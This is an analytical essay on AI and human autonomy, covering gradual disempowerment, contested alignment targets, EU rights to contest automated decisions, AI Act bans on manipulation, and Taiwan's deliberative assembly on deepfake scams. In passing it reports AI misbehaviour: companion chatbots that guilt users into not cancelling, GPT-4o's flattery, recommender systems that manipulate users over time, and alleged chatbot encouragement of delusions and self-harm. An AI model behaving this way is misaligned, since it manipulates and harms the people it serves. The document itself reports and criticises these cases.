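People can keep their judgment intact and still be unable to change anything by acting on it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could bring this about without any AI system rebelling or seizing power. In their view, economies, cultures and states broadly serve people for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on people to function. They think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering.

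In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Shops sell what people want because people have money, and most people have money because someone needs their work. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even harmful ideas have needed living believers to spread them, which has limited the damage they could do.

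AI could weaken each of these ties through a series of sensible local decisions. A company that insists on human judgment loses business to one that does not. As wages shrink, ordinary people control a smaller share of spending. The government comes to rely on taxes from AI profits and automates its offices and police, so it can ignore citizens with fewer consequences. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue and so depend less on their citizens' taxes and consent.

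The obvious remedies can replace one threat to people's autonomy with another. State support for people who have lost their wages prevents poverty, but it leaves them dependent on a government that no longer depends on them. Regulating AI-made culture to protect people's judgment gives the state power over what they read and hear.

This argument passes the test most convincingly. A council that gets its budget from automated businesses and its advice from AI has less reason to read the resident's comment about the forest, even if the resident reasons well, holds values that are entirely their own and writes honestly. Kulveit and colleagues say the drift can occur "even while each individual AI system successfully follows" its goals. Better alignment might even speed it up, since institutions will delegate more readily to systems they can trust.

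It is much harder to say how likely any of this is. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the dependence that helped to create them, though Norway still needed its people to work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques this scenario and a similar one, points out that both assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose influence. That assumption is open to doubt, because a society in which customers run out of money and citizens turn against their government might not keep building better AI.

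Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a convincing plan for preventing the outcome. They suggest measuring how many major decisions AI makes, taxing its revenues, requiring human oversight and improving democratic procedures. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that accept them may fall behind those that do not.

### Who decides what counts as aligned

Calling a model perfectly aligned requires first deciding whom it should be aligned with. In the forest case, the resident may want a one-sided letter, the developer a truthful one, and the neighbours a consultation that is not swamped by machine-written comments. A model could perfectly satisfy any one of these wishes, but not always all of them.

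*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) develops this point into a general account, using the economic idea of a principal, such as an employer, who delegates a task to an agent. Delegation to AI can go wrong because the goal written into the system differs from the real one, because people cannot see what the system is doing, or because the people it affects want different things. Fixing one of these problems may leave the others untouched or make them worse.

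Predictive policing involves all three. A police force wants to reduce crime, but it trains its system on arrest records, which partly reflect where officers have patrolled before. The system sends more officers to the same districts, where they make more arrests, which seem to confirm the prediction. The people who live there bear the consequences and have the least power to correct the system. Engineers might find better data, but they could not use it to decide how many stops of innocent people are acceptable in exchange for a fall in burglary.

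Alignment gets harder as a model's reach grows. LaCroix contrasts general assistants with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists can state AlphaFold's goal precisely, and few people have a stake in changing it. A general assistant is used in schools, clinics and newsrooms, among people who disagree about what it should do. LaCroix concludes that the useful question is whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost", and that only continuing governance can answer it.

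Different institutions would deal with different parts of the problem. Regulators, review boards and liability law can restrict the goals that developers pursue. Audits and incident reports can show outsiders what a system does, and public consultation and representation can widen the group whose interests count. LaCroix also considers the "fair process" view that people who disagree about values could still agree on a legitimate procedure for setting a model's goals. LaCroix replies that a fair procedure can settle who has authority without making the goals measurable or the system transparent, and that powerful groups tend to dominate real procedures.

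LaCroix goes too far in holding that, for sufficiently complex goals, it is impossible in principle to measure how misaligned a system is. A complete score may be impossible, but OpenAI did not need a theory of the human good to establish that GPT-4o had become too flattering. LaCroix's account also applies to its own remedies, because regulators and councils are agents too and can pursue poor measures of success or hide what they do.

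The authority argument holds under the test almost by definition, because the test assumes that someone has already decided whose intentions count. For the same reason, the argument shows that someone must decide but does little to settle whether that should be a company, a legislature or each user.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, also concludes that institutions matter, but starts from a different argument. It compares alignment research with twentieth-century psychology, in which researchers learned much more about mental illness than about living well. It argues that most alignment work steers models away from harm, and that a model can avoid harm without doing anyone much good. The researchers want developers to choose training data, train models and test them with the aim of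 promoting human flourishing, which includes health, meaning, character and close relationships.

This proposal makes protecting autonomy more important, since a model that tries to improve people has more reason to change them. Laukkonen and colleagues recognise the danger of paternalism and distinguish guidance that users have consented to, which helps them live up to their own long-term goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. On this view, the resident could ask the assistant to make them read both sides before writing to the council, but the developer could not make that decision for them.

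They propose "polycentric" governance, or many legitimate centres of oversight, to prevent any one company from defining the good life. Communities would adapt models to their own needs, supported by public constitutions, audits and procedures for settling disputes. So even researchers inside the leading companies, writing in favour of more ambitious training, think that such training needs institutions around it. Their distinction works well when a user knows what they want at the start, but consent means less if the assistant has already helped shape the goals the user consents to.

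### How far better training can answer these arguments

Kanwal and Tran (2026) give the technical side's most developed reply to the moving-target argument in *Constructive Alignment*. They accept that AI will shape people's preferences and propose limits on how it does so. A system would pursue its user's well-being only within constraints. For instance, it must not add to the factual errors behind the user's preferences or shift those preferences too far or too fast, and it must leave the user with a result they endorse in retrospect. When the user's preferences are unclear, it should keep their options open.

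In the toy model, a limit on influence is more useful than looking back. Looking back has the same weakness as Frankfurt's test, because Kanwal and Tran would let the resident judge from 54, after the drift. Suppose the limit is that the assistant may never leave the resident more than ten points from where they would have been without it. The resident is about nine points away after five interactions and would be nearly eleven away after six, so the assistant must stop pulling after the fifth.

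To apply the limit, though, a developer has to choose the number ten and estimate where the resident would have been, which nobody can observe. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that someone must still decide which changes count as improvements. A comparison with no intervention suits cases of manipulation, for example, but it would protect an addiction as much as a considered belief. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a similar point about unstable moral judgments. A developer should follow some changes, such as those that happen when people work out what they think by deciding one case after another, and disregard others, but telling them apart requires knowing what caused the change.

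Another reply is to collect feedback over a longer period, such as by asking people weeks later whether a conversation served them well. Carroll and colleagues find that this helps with influence whose harms appear later. Clickbait attracts attention at first but loses trust over time, so a system trained on long-term feedback learns to avoid it. However, a longer period can also reward slow manipulation. Bob's recommendation system gains nothing by converting him if it plans one step ahead, but gains a great deal if it plans three or more steps ahead. Long-term feedback therefore does little about changes people come to like, although it protects them from changes they come to regret.

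Tomašev and colleagues offer a remedy for the opposite problem, an assistant that keeps its user attached to past values. When the user's circumstances changed, the assistant would influence the user less and update its estimate of the user faster. In the researchers' simulations, this let users adapt. But a real assistant can't directly measure how far someone's values have fallen behind their circumstances, and would have to guess from indirect signs.

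Using several different models is the best technical answer to the aggregation argument. If the 10,000 residents divide evenly among five assistants with independent leanings, each typically two points in size, the town's average moves by about 0.9 points instead of the two expected with a single assistant. The benefit is smaller if the models lean the same way, as they probably will if developers train them on similar text by similar methods. With a correlation of 0.8 between the leanings, the average still moves by about 1.8 points. Variety within one model can help too. LaCroix describes "jury learning", which keeps the judgments of different evaluators separate instead of averaging them. Close personalisation would also preserve differences between neighbours, but it risks anchoring each of them to their own past.

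None of these replies addresses displacement, because they all concern how an assistant treats the person using it. Kulveit and colleagues do list one partly technical idea, AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep pace with automated institutions. Delegates might help the resident influence the council more effectively, but they would not restore the council's need for the resident's work, taxes or cooperation.

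Training also cannot settle who should have the authority to decide. Engineers can show how a model's behaviour changes when they give one group's judgments more weight, and they can implement whatever weighting someone chooses. But someone still has to pick the jurors and set the ten-point limit, and a well-trained model does not give the resident any power to challenge those choices.

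## The view that people need enforceable legal rights

A developer that trains its assistant to respect autonomy can also stop doing so. When the Claude 4 models scored far worse than their predecessors at keeping social boundaries, users had no right to an explanation or to the old behaviour. People who favour legal rights object to users depending on the developer in this way, even if it means no harm. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree whenever someone else could interfere in their life at will, even if that person is kind and never does. A servant with a gentle master, for example, still has to stay on good terms with him. On this view, users of a well-behaved assistant have a similar problem as long as its good behaviour depends on the company's goodwill.

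A legal right lets people demand something without persuading the company that it is profitable. This matters most when the institution has no reason to please them. A chatbot company may lose a customer it offends, but a bank that rejects a loan applicant has already decided to give up their business, and a benefits agency has no competitors. The case for rights is therefore strongest where AI systems make decisions about people, which is also where European law has gone furthest.

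### The right to contest, step by step

The best-known right of this kind is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Suppose the resident from the forest example applies online for a loan to insulate the house, and the bank's software rejects the application within seconds.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the resident's case qualifies. A bank's refusals still count as solely automated if a clerk just clicks "confirm" on each one, because European data protection authorities require review by someone who actually considers the case and has the authority to change the result. But if the clerk reads each file and still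 nearly always agrees with the software, Article 22 probably does not apply.

An automated decision that falls under the article is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. The bank would probably rely on the contract exception. The authorities interpret "necessary" strictly, so the exception fails if the bank had an effective and less intrusive way to decide. A bank with a very large number of applications could argue that it had none.

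Where the bank relies on contract or consent, the resident has at least three further rights: to have a human at the bank intervene, to express a point of view, and to contest the decision. For example, the resident could ask for a person to review the refusal, explain that the missed payment on file belonged to a previous tenant, and ask the bank to reconsider. The bank normally has a month to respond. If it ignores the request, the resident can go to court or complain to the data protection authority, which can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Where a law authorises the automated decision, as it might for a tax office, that law must include its own safeguards.

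The article doesn't define when a challenge should succeed, and it lets the bank's own staff conduct the review. It also doesn't specify what the bank must tell the resident, who may not know a missed payment was on file.

### SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have settled some of this. The first, from December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had turned down a woman after receiving her SCHUFA score, and she asked the agency how it had reached the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only calculated scores and that the lenders made the decisions.

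The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could have been left without an explanation from either company, because the lender did not know how the score worked and the agency had not made the lending decision. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects. The same reasoning should apply to other firms that sell scores, such as those that rank job applicants for employers. It does not apply to a lender that treats the score as one consideration among several, and it is unclear how much reliance counts as drawing "strongly".

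The second ruling, from February 2025, concerned a customer whom an Austrian phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had applied to her data, partly because she needed it to contest the result. A mathematical formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it. If the company claimed trade secrecy, it had to show the disputed information to the authority or court, which would then weigh the two sides' interests.

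The Court added that it might be enough to tell a customer how the result would have changed if their data had been different. Two papers from 2026 give reasons to doubt that this explanation would help the customer much in a dispute.

### Why an explanation may give no ground for reversal

Computer scientists call this kind of information a counterfactual explanation, for example "the bank would have approved the loan if your income had been €5,000 higher". Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish two uses for it in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. People who accept the refusal want advice for next time, which the research literature calls recourse, while people who think the refusal was wrong want grounds for having it revoked, which the bank may not want them to find.

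The two uses call for different information. Advice must concern things a person can change, such as savings or work experience, while evidence of discrimination concerns traits such as race, sex and age, which people mostly can't change. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom the system would have accepted if he had one more year of experience. It would also have accepted him if he were white. Only the second fact helps him challenge the decision, and an employer that chooses which to disclose will choose the first.

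Requiring the employer to disclose everything relevant is difficult because a decision can depend on a combination of characteristics. A system might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her gender were different, but accept her if she were a white man. The employer would find this only by checking both characteristics together. With five characteristics that should not affect the decision, there are 31 combinations to check (2⁵ − 1), and with ten there are 1,023, even if each characteristic has only one alternative.

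Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that three common kinds of explanation, even together with sound human intuitions, can show only that a model makes a mistake somewhere close to the applicant's case. Suppose the resident learns that the bank would have lent to an almost identical applicant who earned €10 more a month. The difference looks arbitrary, but perhaps the bank should refuse both. A tiny difference can also be a good reason to treat applicants differently, as when one is 17 and the other 18. Most models make mistakes somewhere, so the bank can admit to a mistake near the resident's case and still refuse the loan.

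They therefore ask what would show that a decision was wrong by the bank's own standards. Let p(x) be the true probability that a person with characteristics x will repay, and τ the lowest probability the bank accepts. The bank should lend if p(x) > τ, but it has only a model's estimate of p and its own record of x, and either can be wrong. By this standard, if τ is 0.8, the bank is right to refuse people whose chance of repaying is 0.75, even though three in four of them would have repaid.

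The simplest useful evidence against an automated decision is an error in the record. If correcting a wrongly recorded missed payment changes the model's output from refusal to approval, the bank cannot defend the refusal without rejecting its own model's result. Evidence can also come from information the model never received. If software flags a student's essay as cheating, the student can produce early drafts, which may settle the matter.

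The third kind is less familiar. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers that training starts from, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the bank could have trained 100 such models, of which 60 would refuse the resident and 40 would approve. If approval is correct, 60 of the models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 40 are. So a bank that in effect picked one at random had at least a 40 per cent chance of picking a model that was wrong about the resident. This holds only if the resident's data are accurate and the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it chose. It doesn't prove that the refusal was a mistake, but the bank would find it awkward to defend a decision that was close to random.

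Both papers recommend letting people query the model. The resident could enter different data a limited number of times and see the results, instead of relying on the one explanation the bank selects. Huang and Grote also set a lower standard for the evidence than Freiesleben and colleagues do. They think showing a serious possibility of error is enough to trigger a review, and Kenji's second counterfactual would probably meet that standard.

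Huang and Grote discuss critics who object that all this holds software to a higher standard than people, since loan officers rarely explain themselves so fully. The objection has some merit, but a faulty model repeats its mistake for every applicant, and testing how it would respond to different data is far easier than cross-examining a loan officer. These differences make the higher standard easier to justify.

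### What kind of procedure

Evidence is of little use unless someone has to act on it. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the American law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban compare legal procedures for challenging decisions. They classify these by whether the law sets out precise steps or only a broad standard, and by whether it also gives grounds on which a challenge should succeed. Four existing procedures illustrate the possibilities.

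| | Mainly a procedure | Grounds for success as well |
|---|---|---|
| Precise rules | American notices for removing and restoring material that allegedly infringes copyright | American disputes over credit card bills |
| A broad standard | Article 22 of the GDPR | The European "right to be forgotten" by search engines |

The credit card rules show how much a legislature can specify. A customer has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most, and it may not collect the disputed sum in the meantime. The law also lists what counts as a billing error. Under Article 22, by contrast, the bank largely designs its own review, and the resident has no loan while waiting for the outcome.

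Kaminski and Urban want the United States to adopt a right to contest AI decisions, in keeping with its tradition of due process. Their comparison suggests that Europe's version needs more detail, at least for common decisions such as loans and benefits, where the same disputes recur. But precise rules also encourage organisations to process challenges in bulk. Copyright owners, for example, have used software to send millions of takedown notices, some of them mistaken.

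### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers some of the decisions that Article 22 misses. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, such as one that assesses credit, screens job applicants or allocates public benefits, even if a human makes the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

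However, Article 86 does not give people a right to have the decision reconsidered. A resident who learns that the credit score counted heavily would still need Article 22, or another law such as a ban on discrimination, to challenge the decision. The weakness that Freiesleben and colleagues identify is therefore more serious in Article 86.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems will also apply later than planned. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, gave final approval to an amendment of the Act in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July and postpones these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems used in credit,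 hiring and benefits. A legal note published by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, concludes that the Act's basic structure remains intact.

Article 86 is not among the postponed duties and appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But it refers to high-risk systems, and the Commission's proposal delayed the rules that classify systems as high-risk along with the duties themselves. A bank could therefore argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027, so the right does not apply before then. Because the Act already lists the relevant uses in an annex, it could also be read the opposite way. Until a court decides, applicants would be safer relying on the explanation they can claim under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling than on Article 86.

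### What the EU may do to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend several EU digital laws. *Beyond Simplification*, an analysis by the European digital rights network EDRi, identifies two changes to the article. The Commission wanted to turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions, and to let companies count automation as necessary for a contract even where a human could make the same decision. EDRi warned that automated decisions could become the default in hiring and lending. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of their joint opinion, the EU's data protection authorities also wanted to keep the prohibition and asked for a clearer rule on contracts.

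In March 2026 the Council seemed to have agreed with the critics. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) says the changes to Article 22 "appear to have been removed" from the Council's first compromise. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a shorter post from the same month, was more definite and described the weakening of the article as "no longer present".

Later drafts show that this was only partly true. In April the Council's presidency circulated an explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), which kept the prohibition with limited exceptions. The note also presented a new version of recital 38, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles of an EU law. Under this version, a company that relies on the contract exception need not show that the decision could be made only by automated means. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026),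 a full draft from May, includes the same clarification and keeps the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision.

So the Council rejected the Commission's reversal of the rule but kept much of the looser test for contracts. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) points out that recitals can influence how courts interpret a law but are not binding as its articles are. A bank could still cite this recital against the authorities' strict reading of "necessary". The resident would keep the right to contest a refusal, but fewer automated refusals would be unlawful.

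The May draft also narrows the Commission's proposal to let companies refuse requests for personal data from people who abuse their right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A bank might have tried to use that proposal against an applicant collecting evidence for a dispute. Under the May draft, the bank would have to show that the applicant had an abusive intention, such as provoking a refusal in order to claim compensation.

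According to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, the member states agreed their 179-page negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* summarises the position's main changes to the GDPR and lists none to Article 22. That suggests the October position stays close to the May draft, with the prohibition intact and a looser reading of the contract exception, although a news summary could easily omit a recital.

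None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has to adopt its own position before negotiations can start, and members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. In the meantime, the original Article 22 applies, as the Court has interpreted it in two rulings.

### When there is no decision to appeal

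All these rights apply to decisions about a person, so they offer no remedy for a gradual change in the resident's view of the forest. The GDPR would let the resident obtain the chat records, but the resident would have to suspect something before asking for them.

The AI Act therefore bans some kinds of influence outright. Article 5(1)(a) concerns manipulative techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) concerns the exploitation of vulnerable people. Both bans have applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

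A hypothetical widower pays €15 a month for a companion chatbot and talks to it every evening. When he tries to cancel, it tells him that it will be heartbroken and that nobody else understands him as it does, and he stays. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined how popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye, and found guilt and similar tactics in roughly four in ten farewells. To establish a breach of Article 5(1)(a), a regulator would have to prove every element in the table.

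| Element of Article 5(1)(a) | The widower's chatbot |
|---|---|
| A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Likely. The plea implies feelings for which the company has no good evidence, and it works through guilt. |
| The aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour | Likely. He meant to leave and stayed. |
| An appreciable loss of the ability to make an informed decision | Arguable. He knows the price and knows that he is talking to software, but the plea exploits his attachment to it. |
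| A decision he would not otherwise have made | Hard to prove for one man. The company could compare cancellations with and without the plea. |
| Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Doubtful if he loses only €15 a month. Stronger if he withdraws from his friends or his depression worsens. |

The word "purposefully" seems to bring back the problem of intention, since a chatbot may have learned to plead simply because training rewarded longer conversations. The Act reduces this problem by covering techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that aim, and its preamble states that a company need not have intended the harm. In guidelines published in February 2025, the Commission also accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone planning it. This brings the law fairly close to Klenk's view of manipulation as negligence.

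Article 5(1)(b) looks like a better fit because it doesn't require a manipulative technique or a loss of the ability to decide. It applies if the system exploits a person's vulnerability, materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. But the vulnerability must result from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Commission's guidelines exclude loneliness as such, because anyone can be lonely, and refer such cases to Article 5(1)(a). The widower would qualify if the chatbot exploited frailty from old age or a disabling depression. A healthy man of 45 who had just moved to a new city would not, even if the chatbot treated him the same way.

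The requirement of significant harm is the main limit on both bans. Harm can build up over time, and the Commission's guidelines mention companion apps that foster emotional dependence as a possible source of it. But the harm must be something other than the loss of autonomy. If a chatbot manipulates a man into a decision he would not otherwise have made, and he is no worse off in any other way, he has no case under Article 5. One reason for such a high threshold is that a ban on all influence short of rational argument would cover much advertising and many love letters. Those who think people should be left to choose develop this objection.

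Older consumer law may protect the widower better. The EU's rules on unfair commercial practices prohibit traders from using undue influence to make customers take decisions they would not otherwise take, and they apply even without significant harm. But they cover only commercial decisions, so they could apply to the widower's decision about his subscription but not to the resident's opinion about the forest.

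### Enforcement and the American lawsuits

There seem to be no published decisions under Article 5(1)(a) or (b) yet. The nearest European case is from 2025, when Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million under the GDPR. The fine was for processing personal data without a proper legal basis and failing to check users' ages, violations that are much easier to prove than manipulation.

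The bans also differ from Article 22 in who can use them. Someone who suspects manipulation can complain to the authority that supervises AI products, but the AI Act does not entitle them to a ruling or to compensation. Consumer organisations can sue on behalf of a group. The bans therefore protect individuals only if an official or an organisation takes up the case. The Act also requires companies to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system, but the widower already knew that he was, and knowing it did not help him. EACCNY's note confirms that the amendment left the August 2026 start date for these transparency rules in place.

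*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. It also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

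The states' approach avoids part of the difficulty of proving influence on thought. A claim that OpenAI misled the public about safety rests on the company's own recorded statements, so a state need not reconstruct how a particular user's beliefs changed. The approach also places the burden on officials with lawyers and investigative powers instead of on people who may not realise anything has happened to them. But like Article 5, the suits concentrate on grave harm. An attorney general would have much weaker grounds to sue over an assistant that gently moved a town's opinion on a housing development, particularly if its maker had never promised that it wouldn't.

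California has also given individuals a right to sue. A law signed in October 2025 requires companies that run companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to software wherever a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. If the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can claim damages of at least $1,000. These duties are modest, but users can enforce them without proving that a chatbot manipulated them, which is far harder for a court to judge than whether a company displayed a notice.

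## The view that public deliberation should set the rules

A right to contest lets the resident challenge the bank's refusal but gives them no part in writing the rules. EU legislators decided that Article 5 would ban manipulation only where it does significant harm, and staff at OpenAI decided what a model should do about the lava cake. Deliberative democrats argue that rules like these are choices about values. They want the people who live under the rules to make those choices, after learning about the issue and discussing it with people who disagree.

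The resident's assistant raises many such choices, including whether it should mention the endangered species when the resident asks for a letter supporting the new homes, and whether it may ever argue for a moral position. Engineering expertise cannot settle these questions. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) objects that even those who warn urgently about AI treat the public as people to protect or win over, and never ask what they want. DemNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, likewise argues that companies, experts and politicians cannot answer such political questions alone.

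Companies already collect ratings from users, but each rating concerns one conversation and can reward flattery, as the GPT-4o episode showed. Polls can cover the rules themselves, but people may form their opinions seconds after hearing the question. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) notes that polls give only a broad indication of how the public would judge different proposals.

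Deliberation is meant to find out what people would think after hearing the arguments. Anthropic and OpenAI already appeal to what a user would accept on reflection, but they have to guess what that is. A public body can give people the time and information to reflect, though it can do this only with a sample of people and only about general rules.

### How a mini-public works

Suppose a town council wants to offer residents an AI assistant that answers questions about planning, and calls a mini-public of 50 people to help set its rules. The council first sets a mandate, which consists of a question and a promise about what it will do with the answer. In a few weekends, 50 people can settle a question like "Should the assistant ever argue for or against a development?", but not one as broad as "What should we do about AI?"

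The organisers then send invitations to residents at random. Suppose 300 people volunteer and 120 of them are over 65, an age group that makes up only a fifth of the town. A quota gives the over-65s ten of the 50 seats, and a lottery within each age group fills the seats. An older volunteer has a one in twelve chance of a seat, compared with two in nine for a younger volunteer. Quotas correct only the imbalances that organisers choose to measure. If people who enjoy arguing about technology volunteer more readily at every age, the mini-public will still have too many of them.

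Selection by lot also changes members' incentives. DemNext's founder, Claudia Chwalisz, told the podcast Denizen that members don't have to seek re-election or finance a campaign, so lobbyists have less to offer them.

Organisers then prepare a briefing on the facts and options, ideally checked by people on opposing sides, because whoever picks the options can decide much of the outcome. The members discuss the briefing in small groups and question experts, while facilitators stop the most talkative from taking over. According to *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, moderated discussion among people with different views appears to reduce polarisation, but the evidence came from in-person meetings.

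A citizens' assembly usually ends by writing recommendations and voting on them. A deliberative poll, another kind of mini-public, instead surveys each member before and after the discussion. Either way, the authority should have to publicly accept or reject the results and give reasons.

Authorities neglect this last duty most often. In 2019 President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. In a July 2026 talk (archive.tw, 2026), Tang calls for an "engagement contract", which tells people in advance how their contributions will affect a decision. Without one, assembly members may spend several weekends producing a report that nobody is required to read.

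### Taiwan's 2024 assembly

The most complete example concerning AI comes from Taiwan. In 2024 scammers there were using deepfakes, realistic AI-made images and videos, to impersonate well-known people such as Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, in online advertisements. The Ministry of Digital Affairs, which Tang then led, organised a deliberative poll with a Taiwanese university and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The poll covered the broader question of how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", roughly the accuracy and traceability of what people see online.

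According to the official report, *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen numbers and received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate of under 1 per cent. The organisers chose participants from the respondents to match the population by gender, age and region. They also planned to recruit about 50 digital professionals through companies and online networks, so selection was not entirely random.

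Seven experts advised on a handbook that set out arguments for and against each proposal. On 23 March, 447 people met online in 44 groups, 12 of them made up of people with digital jobs. Software managed speaking time and prompted quieter members to talk. The participants watched two short videos, discussed the proposals in two sessions and put questions to a panel of eight experts. Participedia, a database of such exercises, records that 436 participants stayed throughout and completed both surveys.

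| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear the main responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should bear the main responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| The government should heavily fine platforms whose misuse of AI harms information integrity | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| The government should suspend AI systems that break the standards until someone corrects them | 90.4% | 83.5% |
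| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data | 83.1% | 55.6% |

Most of the figures barely moved, but support for disclosing algorithms fell by 27.5 percentage points. The ministry doesn't explain why. Participants may have learned that published algorithms help scammers avoid detection, or become less sure that disclosure would help. A poll taken that morning would have given legislators a very different idea of how many people wanted disclosure.

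The first two rows are less impressive because participants could avoid the choice the organisers had posed between strengthening self-regulation and strengthening government supervision. Participants answered a separate question about each, and at least 71 per cent must have agreed both that platforms should bear the main responsibility and that the government should.

The participants were also unrepresentative. About 88 per cent had been to college or university, far more than in the population, and 93 per cent needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with 54 per cent of Taiwan's workforce. The organisers weighted the results by gender, age and region, but this would not have corrected for the differences in education and computer use.

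### The laws that followed

In *A Good Enough Ancestor*, testimony to the Canadian Senate, Tang (2026) recalls that participants in the assembly had to convince the nine others at their table before an idea could go further. This required consent in Tang's sense, meaning that everyone at the table could live with the proposal, so the most drastic proposals did not advance. A language model then combined the tables' ideas into a single package.

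According to Tang, the package would label unsigned advertisements as probable scams, make platforms liable for losses from deepfake advertisements, and slow down the services of platforms that refused to comply. More than 85 per cent of the participants supported it, and the rest could accept it. Although no party had a majority, Tang says the legislature passed a law on digital signatures in May and an anti-fraud law in July.

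The ministry's report is more modest. It contains no such package, and describes the assembly's results as corresponding to an anti-fraud bill that the cabinet had recently proposed. The citizens may have shaped the bill, or officials may already have been planning something similar and learned from the assembly that it would be popular. Even in the second case, the assembly would have been useful to a government that needed opposition votes.

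The anti-fraud law does contain measures much like those Tang describes. According to Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a law firm's summary, the law covers the largest advertising platforms, including Google, Facebook, LINE and TikTok. They must verify who places and pays for advertisements, and ensure that advertisements disclose any deepfake of a person. Once the authorities notify a platform of a suspected scam, it has 24 hours to remove or block the advertisement. A platform that fails to meet these duties may have to compensate victims jointly with the advertiser. Fines start at NT$200,000 and normally go up to NT$10 million (about US$345,000), and the government can restrict a platform's traffic for serious violations.

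Citing official sources, Tang says deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94 per cent during 2025 and considers the problem "all but solved", but enforcement records from the middle of that year give reason for caution. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the digital ministry fined Meta, which owns Facebook, NT$15 million for failing to disclose who had sponsored advertisements. Between 18 June and 14 July, Taipei's city government alone notified the company of 1,763 infractions on Facebook, according to a later report in the Taipei Times (2025). That many infractions could remain even after a large fall in scams, but the platforms were clearly not yet keeping scams out.

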